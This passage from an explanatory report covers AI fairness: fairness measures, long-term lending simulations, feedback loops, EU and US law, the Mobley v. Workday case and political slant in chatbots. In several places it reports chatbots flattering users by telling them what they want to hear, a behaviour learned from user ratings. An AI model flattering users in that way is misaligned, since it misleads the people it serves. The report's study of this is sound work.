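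Part of that increase probably occurred because post-training made the models more responsive to applications, which they had hardly responded to before. Afterwards they gave qualifications three to five times as much weight, and the penalty for disability grew by less than that. The training data may explain the contrast between groups. In the safety examples used to train OLMo 3, support for the equality of disabled people was 34% rarer than similar content about gender and 40% rarer than content about race. Adding more examples that support disabled people's equality is an obvious remedy, but the researchers did not test it.

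### Repairs for political slant

Group fairness measures compare decisions about people, and most of them require a record of who was qualified. A chatbot answering a question about abortion makes no such decision, and there is no such record. A developer could treat viewpoints as the groups, but demographic parity would then require the chatbot to endorse as many left-wing claims as right-wing ones, even if more of one side's claims were false.

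A tester could adapt equal opportunity to factual questions by collecting 100 true statements that are awkward for the left and 100 that are awkward for the right, then counting how many of each the chatbot confirms. If it confirms 95 of one set and 80 of the other, it has a slant that accuracy can't justify, since all the statements are true. However, the test is fair only if the tester chooses the statements fairly.

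Paired requests and written rules of objectivity work better where people disagree about values, because testers can use them to judge the answers without assuming that one side is correct. To detect a chatbot that tells everyone what they want to hear, testers also have to ask the same question while posing as users with different politics.

The repair again depends on the source of the bias. A developer can rewrite a slanted system prompt or combine one-sided user ratings with ratings from the general population. Training on balanced examples can also remove a slant, though not with every training method. Simple instructions seem more useful here than in hiring, since Americans rated models' answers as less biased after researchers told the models to be neutral.

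### Sources of bias and measures compared

The table's first three rows assume that the groups are equally qualified, the distortion is random and data are plentiful. In those rows, "under conditions" refers to Blum and Stangl's two inequalities. For a small group with accurate records, it means that a better rule exists and that the program has enough examples to find it.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Calibration | Reweighting |
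|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people missing | Not if measured on the record | Under conditions | Under conditions | Does not work | Works |
| Qualified people mislabelled | Under conditions | Under conditions | Does not work | Does not work | Works |
| Both, or with unqualified people missing too | Not if measured on the record | Under conditions | Does not work | Does not work | Does not work |
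| Small group, accurate records | Does not work | Under conditions | Under conditions | Does not work | Under conditions |
| Wrong target | Does not work | Does not work | Does not work | Does not work | Does not work |
| Political slant | Does not fit | Only for factual claims | Only for factual claims | Does not fit | Only if training examples are the cause |

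## Do the repairs last when a model keeps learning?

A model can pass a fairness test when it goes into use and fail it a year later, even if nobody tampers with it. Loans change borrowers' finances, people stop using services that treat them badly, and a lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, that earlier work studied static measures of fairness, which leave these effects out.

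### When a loan does harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness constraints help the people they are supposed to protect. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. In one version, a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan. For a borrower who repays with probability p:

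average change in score = 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

average profit = p − 4 × (1 − p)

Borrowers gain on average if p is above 67%, but the bank profits only if p is above 80%. Between those figures, a loan would help the borrower but lose the bank money, and below 67% it would hurt both.

Suppose a small group B has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

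| Loans to group B | Change in the group's average score (points) | Bank's profit (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40 | +12 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | −40 |
| 70 | −6 | −60 |

With no constraint, the bank makes 20 loans. Now suppose a larger group A has 900 applicants, of whom 630 (70%) have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. Cutting group A's rate to 20% would lose the bank 450 good customers. Raising group B's rate to 70% costs less, so the bank does that, and group B's average score falls by 6 points instead of rising by 10.5.

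Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that equal rates did no harm. Equal opportunity did no harm in either case, but in other settings it lowers a group's scores where equal approval rates would raise them. It can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint.

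The credit scores were real, but the gains and losses per loan were assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending. It also assumes that the bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying. If the bank underestimates that chance for group B, it already lends the group too little, and a constraint that increases lending is more likely to help. The result is therefore a weaker objection to fairness constraints when biased records make qualified applicants look risky.

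Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank instead give up a fixed amount of profit to raise the disadvantaged group's scores as much as possible. In the example, giving up 10 units would pay for loans to the 20 people with a 70% chance of repaying, which would bring the group's average score to its highest. But the bank would need a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers.

People may also respond to a policy by changing how hard they try to qualify. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes research in which the same constraint could reduce or reinforce a disparity. The constraint helped if acceptance mainly gave people an advantage, but not if acceptance mainly weakened their motivation.

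### When a fairer policy pays for itself

The applicants with a 70% chance of repaying lose the bank money today but may become good customers. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) treat lending to such people as an investment. They limit the gap between two groups' average scores and calculate the lost profit. In a single round, a strict limit can eliminate nearly all the profit, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, simple policies that prioritize raising scores can close the gap at little cost.

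Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied when a fairer policy eventually benefits the bank too. This depends on applicants just below the bank's break-even point. Suppose an applicant has a 79% chance of repaying, so the bank expects to lose 0.05 units on her loan. If she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 85%, and that loan is worth 0.25 units to the bank. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time. The chance of a second loan is therefore worth 0.79 × 0.25, or about 0.20 units, so the bank gains about 0.15 units overall by accepting her.

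They proved that giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice if accepting people at the break-even point makes them less costly to the bank later than refusing them would. When each policy is judged on the population it has produced, some fairer policy does at least as well for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. The proof covers a version of fairness that improves the worse-off group's position without lowering any group's acceptance rate. If the aim is instead to equalise the groups, the bank may also turn away good customers from the better-off group, so the result holds only if its gains from the other group outweigh that loss.

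But the lender's gain doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. A lender that judges its decisions by accuracy can benefit when borrowers default, because their scores fall and they become easier to classify as bad risks.

### When a badly served group leaves

A system can also lose people without refusing anyone, as when non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the process with a simple formula:

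users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

Suppose 1,000 people from each group join every round, and the share of each group's users who leave equals the model's error rate for that group. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, while one with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. The smaller group supplies a sixth of the data, so a program that minimises the average error gives even less weight to its errors.

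This can happen even if the groups start out equal. In one simulation, a single rule worked well for two groups of the same size, but the best rule for either group was right only half the time for the other. Chance made one group slightly smaller, and training began to favour the larger one. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to concentrate on the people the model serves worst, whoever they are. The loss measures how wrong the model is for one person. The program ignores everyone whose loss is below a cut-off η, and for everyone else it counts:

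(loss − η)²

The program then minimises the average of these numbers. In this invented example, 90 people are in the majority, 10 are in the minority, and η is 1.5.

| | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Ordinary average | Average with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.30 | 0.625 |
| Rule 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.46 | 0.025 |

Ordinary training picks Rule 1, while the new method picks Rule 2. The program needs each person's loss but not their group, though the developer has to guess how small the smallest group might be to choose η. In the simulation, this method stopped the decline and kept accuracy at about 80%.

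The researchers also tested the method on 1,000 people, who retyped tweets in African American English or standard English with autocomplete and then said whether they would keep using it. Among those who typed African American English, the new method raised the share who said yes from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly among the others. If people acted on their answers, half as many would leave each round and the group would settle at twice the size. But the researchers only simulated those later rounds, and they assigned the dialects, so participants did not necessarily speak the one they typed.

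The method has other drawbacks besides slightly worse service for the majority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Mislabelled records and records planted by an attacker can also produce high losses, so the program may give them extra weight.

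Refusals can also drive people away. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who opt out of a lending system after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers.

### Equal every year but unequal overall

Enforcing a fairness measure at every step doesn't guarantee that it holds over the whole period. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations by D'Amour and colleagues at Google that extended Liu's lending model to many rounds. The bank met equal opportunity in each round, meaning it accepted qualified people from each group at the same rate, but over the whole run those rates differed between the groups.

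| Qualified applicants accepted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Most of group B's qualified people applied in the year when the bank was strict. Whether that is unfair depends on why it happened. If the refusals in year 1 discouraged group B from applying in year 2, there was a real harm that the yearly figures don't show. The bank has a better defence if the timing was a coincidence.

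Another option is to track what happens to people rather than acceptance rates. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure whether both groups' qualifications improve equally over time. They divide any difference into the direct effect of decisions, their delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and the effect of the environment alone. A lender can reduce the first two by changing its policy, but not the third.

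### Fairness towards people the system refused

Selective labels make most of these measures hard to check. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that if a lender checks equal opportunity using only accepted applicants, every policy passes, because the acceptance rate is 100% in every group.

Their method predicts the missing outcomes and limits how much wrong predictions can distort the comparison. For each group, the distortion in the estimated share of people who can repay is:

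rejection rate × average prediction error among rejected people

If a lender refuses half of a group and overestimates the repayment rate of that half by 10 percentage points, the whole group looks 5 points more creditworthy than it is. To keep the true gap between two groups below 5 points, the lender can keep both the observed gap and the two groups' combined distortion below 2.5 points. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter.

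Training also penalises a policy if the people it accepts differ too much from those it refuses. The lender therefore accepts some uncertain applicants, and their outcomes improve its predictions. The table shows averages from simulations in which the lender started with 1,000 units.

| Lender's policy | Gap in equal opportunity (points) | Lender's funds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 38 | 1,625 |
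| Three methods that check fairness among accepted people only | 30–41 | 1,627–1,630 |
| New method | 3 | 1,246 |
| New method, but always refuses the applicants it is least likely to accept | 5 | 1,326 |
| Comparison method that knows everyone's true outcome | 5 | 1,157 |

The new method nearly eliminated the gap, but the lender's average gain was about 60% smaller than under the profit-maximising policy. Always refusing the least promising applicants recovered some of the difference. In a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make the groups equally qualified, no method got the gap below 12 points.

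The simulations started with real data but followed invented rules. In the lending test, for example, a score rose one step after a repayment and fell one step after a default. The method also assumes that the way people respond to decisions doesn't change, and that everyone it might refuse had some chance of being accepted earlier. None of these lending studies followed real borrowers under competing policies, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

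### Who pays for experiments?

A lender can learn about the people it usually refuses by approving some of them at random. The table shows what 100 such loans would cost, using the gains and losses from Liu's model.

| True chance of repaying (%) | Lender's profit (units) | Average change in borrowers' scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | +25 | +41 |
| 75 | −25 | +19 |
| 60 | −100 | −15 |

If the lender was wrong to refuse these people, the trial pays for itself. If 75% repay, the lender loses money and borrowers gain on average, though the 25 who default still lose 150 points each. If only 60% repay, both sides lose. It therefore makes sense to start with applicants just below the threshold and to keep the loans small.

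Even then, groups with few records would take part in most of the experiments and bear the burden, because lenders know least about them, while later applicants would get much of the benefit.

Random decisions are harder to justify in criminal justice. Valdrighi and colleagues mention the ethical problem of deciding bail by a coin flip. If a defendant released this way commits a crime, the victim is harmed because of the experiment. Courts can instead compare strict and lenient judges, since lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have kept in jail. Police have a similar problem with districts they never patrol.

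### Checks after every update

A developer also needs a fixed test set that it never uses for training. A set taken from the running system isn't enough because, as Srinivasan points out, it may leave out everyone who was refused a loan. Outcomes from trial loans would fill that gap. The set must also include enough people from each group. If a group's true error rate is 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points when 100 of its members are tested and about 2 when 1,000 are.

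A fixed test set becomes outdated as people change, so the developer should also test the model on a fresh sample. If errors rise on the fixed set, the model has got worse. If they rise only on the fresh sample, the users or their circumstances have probably changed.

Keeping original data in the training set can slow drift, as it did for the news model that learned from its own text. It also helps keep a group represented as its members leave. If a minority falls from 20% to 5% of new records, it still makes up 12.5% of a training set that is half old and half new. But old records preserve old prejudices, so the developer may have to correct those records first. For chatbots, careful selection of a model's own text and pooled user feedback can also limit drift.

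Each audit should compare the new model with the original version as well as the previous one. Suppose a developer accepts any update that widens a gap by less than 3 points. Five updates that each widen it by 2 points would all pass, even though together they would widen it by 10 points.

Auditors should also count the users who have left. If a service has an error rate of 5% for 900 users and 40% for another 100, the average is 8.5%. If those 100 people leave, the average falls to 5%, although the service hasn't improved for anyone.

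## What does the law require of data, design and feedback?

Most of the checks and repairs described so far are voluntary for companies. The European Union will make some of them compulsory for high-risk systems from December 2027. US law gives developers more freedom but lets people sue when a system's results are discriminatory.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm an unchecked system can do. In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning program to detect errors and fraud in benefit claims. It used nationality as a risk factor and gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. According to Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums. The families struggled to contest the program's decisions because they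 couldn't find out how it had reached them.

### Data rules in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it calls high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test these systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, addresses most of the problems that can distort that data.

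| What developers must do | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Examine their assumptions about what the data measure | A wrong target, such as medical costs in place of illness |
| Manage how they label and clean the data | Labels that reflect raters' prejudices |
| Make the data sufficiently representative and as complete as possible | Missing people |
| Identify gaps and how to fill them | No outcomes for people the system refused |
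| Look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and reduce them | Accurate records of unfair decisions |

Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. The bank's model in the first section was perfectly calibrated but failed the other three measures, and Article 10 doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. Technical standards are meant to help developers comply, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules.

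Deman argues that the Act works like a product-safety law. It regulates bias as a technical fault and leaves the question of whether someone has suffered discrimination to other EU laws. A developer could therefore comply with Article 10 and still lose a discrimination case.

### Permission to use sensitive data

To calculate most fairness measures, a tester has to know which group each person belongs to. But EU privacy law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for.

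The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. Until July 2026, it covered only the developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of all other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits. The wider exception doesn't oblige anyone to test for bias.

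A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must limit access, record why it needed the data, and must not share the data with other parties. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but lawmakers restored "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

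Some of these conditions could make bias harder to control over time. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. If the bias returns after an update, the company may have to collect the data again. The ban on passing data to others could also hinder outside audits.

Companies can already use the exception, but the duty to look for bias takes effect later. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An employer could therefore use a hiring tool released in November 2027 for years without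 its developer ever having to meet Article 10.

### Feedback loops and poisoned data

Article 15(4), as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also deal with any feedback loops that remain.

A lender whose model updates itself after every repayment would clearly fall under this rule. A lender that trains a new model once a year might argue that the rule does not apply, because each model stops learning when it goes into use. Article 10 would still require the developer to examine each new training set for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

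Some feedback loops involve no learning, as when a lender predicts defaults and then causes them by charging higher interest rates. Article 15's general requirement of robustness might cover such cases. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that feedback loops can cause distribution shift, in which the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Deman is less confident about the Act as a whole and finds that it leaves a gap on emergent bias, which appears only once people use a system.

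Article 15(5) requires protection against outsiders who try to manipulate a high-risk system, including measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It's less clear whether this covers someone who rates answers dishonestly from an ordinary account. Most general chatbots fall outside these rules because their developers don't intend them for a high-risk use.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

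US discrimination law depends less on how a developer built a system. Disparate treatment, such as setting a screening tool to reject women, is hard to prove when a model has learned to score women lower without anyone intending it.

A claim of disparate impact requires no proof of intent. In employment, the main law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Applicants must first show that a particular practice, such as a screening tool, disproportionately excludes their group. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would serve its purpose.

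This approach can cover biased data, poor design and feedback loops, because applicants don't have to prove which of them caused the gap. The last step also makes it risky for an employer to ignore a model that is just as accurate but treats groups more equally.

US law restricts how an employer can repair a biased tool. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. It is therefore safer for employers to look for a fairer model and apply the same cut-off to everyone than to set separate cut-offs for each group.

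The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory. The EEOC's guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms has also disappeared. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a law, but they are less likely to have a federal agency's support.

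### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these rules for hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday, whose products help employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, filed it in 2023, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. Four other plaintiffs over 40 have joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* records.

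Workday wasn't the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent. The court allowed that theory to proceed in July 2024. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had supported the theory in a brief. Vendor liability matters because an employer who buys a screening tool may know little about its training data or design. If only employers were liable, the vendor would have less reason to fix a biased tool, even though it is best able to do so.

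According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's software relies on flawed training data and reflects employers' own biases. Some employers can switch features on or off, so applicants may not all have faced the same system.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin nevertheless gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim by applicants aged 40 and over. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. It said its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as quoted by People of Color in Tech. Once both sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a joint claim.

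In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the district court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in 2017. Workday argued that a later Supreme Court decision had undermined the 2017 ruling. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of March 6, 2026 changed little.

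Lin ruled again on June 22, 2026, mostly in the plaintiffs' favour. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the correct procedure.

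Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools make no hiring decisions, consider only qualifications, and undergo rigorous testing for harm to protected groups. The testing would be a strong defence if it covered the right groups and outcomes. The claim to consider only qualifications is weaker, because an employment gap can suggest both a lack of experience and an illness.

The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone. So far, it has ruled mainly on which allegations can go forward.

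### The problem of proof

Many workers never get a case as far as Mobley has because they don't know how an employer used AI. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in 2026, alleging that it had used discriminatory AI tools to select people for layoffs. They say Meta targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave.

In July, Judge William Orrick refused to stop Meta from completing the layoffs. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) quotes him explaining the workers' difficulty: "they were not in the rooms where it happened." The ruling shows how hard it is to obtain evidence quickly, but it does not show that the layoffs were fair.

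The workers had also signed agreements to settle disputes through private arbitration, which prevents them from suing as a group. Arbitration is confidential, so even a worker who proves that a system discriminates may be unable to share the evidence with colleagues. This is a particular problem for claims of disparate impact, which one person's experience can rarely establish.

### What Colorado and California require

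Colorado originally planned to regulate bias more directly. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the systems' impact every year. The act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a narrower replacement on May 14.

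The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public services. From January 1, 2027, developers must tell the organisations that use these tools what kinds of data the tools were trained on and what their known limitations are. Those organisations must tell people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the tool's role within 30 days.

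The person can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review, which the organisation must offer if it's commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply accept the tool's output. This matters because doctors and recruiters in earlier studies often followed biased software. But the right to correct data doesn't cover predictions or scores. A job applicant could fix a wrong employment date but couldn't use this right to change an unfair score based on accurate dates.

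DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the state's new law no longer includes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law may still help people bring cases under older discrimination laws by making them aware that an organisation used AI. It creates no new right to sue, but it clarifies how courts should assign fault in existing kinds of discrimination cases, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

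The state was still drafting the detailed rules in October 2026. The attorney general's office said it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least another 12 months. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC* that, as of November 20, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, along with California's privacy rules on automated decisions. California also has its own discrimination law, which is part of the case against Workday.

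Colorado's law excludes advertising, so it wouldn't help women who never see a job ad. The Dutch and French rulings against Meta relied on discrimination law instead.

### Political neutrality in government contracts

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build ideological judgements into their answers unless users ask for those judgements or can readily see them.

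In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documentation about each model and a way for users to report bad answers. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing material such as system prompts and test results, which could reveal a slanted instruction like some of those xAI gave Grok. The ban on intentional slant does less to address an unintended political lean that a model picked up from its training data.

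The order may also encourage a slant. It uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and links it to ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, but it names no comparable conservative ideas. A company that wants government contracts might train its model to avoid these subjects, even when the evidence is relevant. For example, a model might not mention that identical résumés got more callbacks under distinctively White names.

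Supporters of the order can point to Gemini's images of racially diverse German soldiers as the kind of distortion it is meant to prevent. They can also reply that the order's truthfulness requirement protects accurate answers about discrimination. That protection depends on how agencies judge the answers, since a vendor could lose a contract if an agency considers its model biased.

### Slant that these laws don't cover

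None of these rules requires a chatbot sold to the public to be politically balanced. A company may tell its chatbot to favour one party, or let it learn from ratings to agree with every user. The EU's high-risk rules generally don't apply, and Colorado's law exempts chatbots that aren't meant for making important decisions about people, as long as their terms of use prohibit it. Discrimination law is little help either, because a user who gets a slanted answer hasn't been refused a job or a loan.

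Lawmakers could require companies to publish their system prompts and the results of tests for political bias. This would expose some deliberate slants without requiring lawmakers to define neutrality or prescribe what a chatbot should say. It would help less against flattery that a chatbot learns from user feedback, which may not appear in any written instruction.
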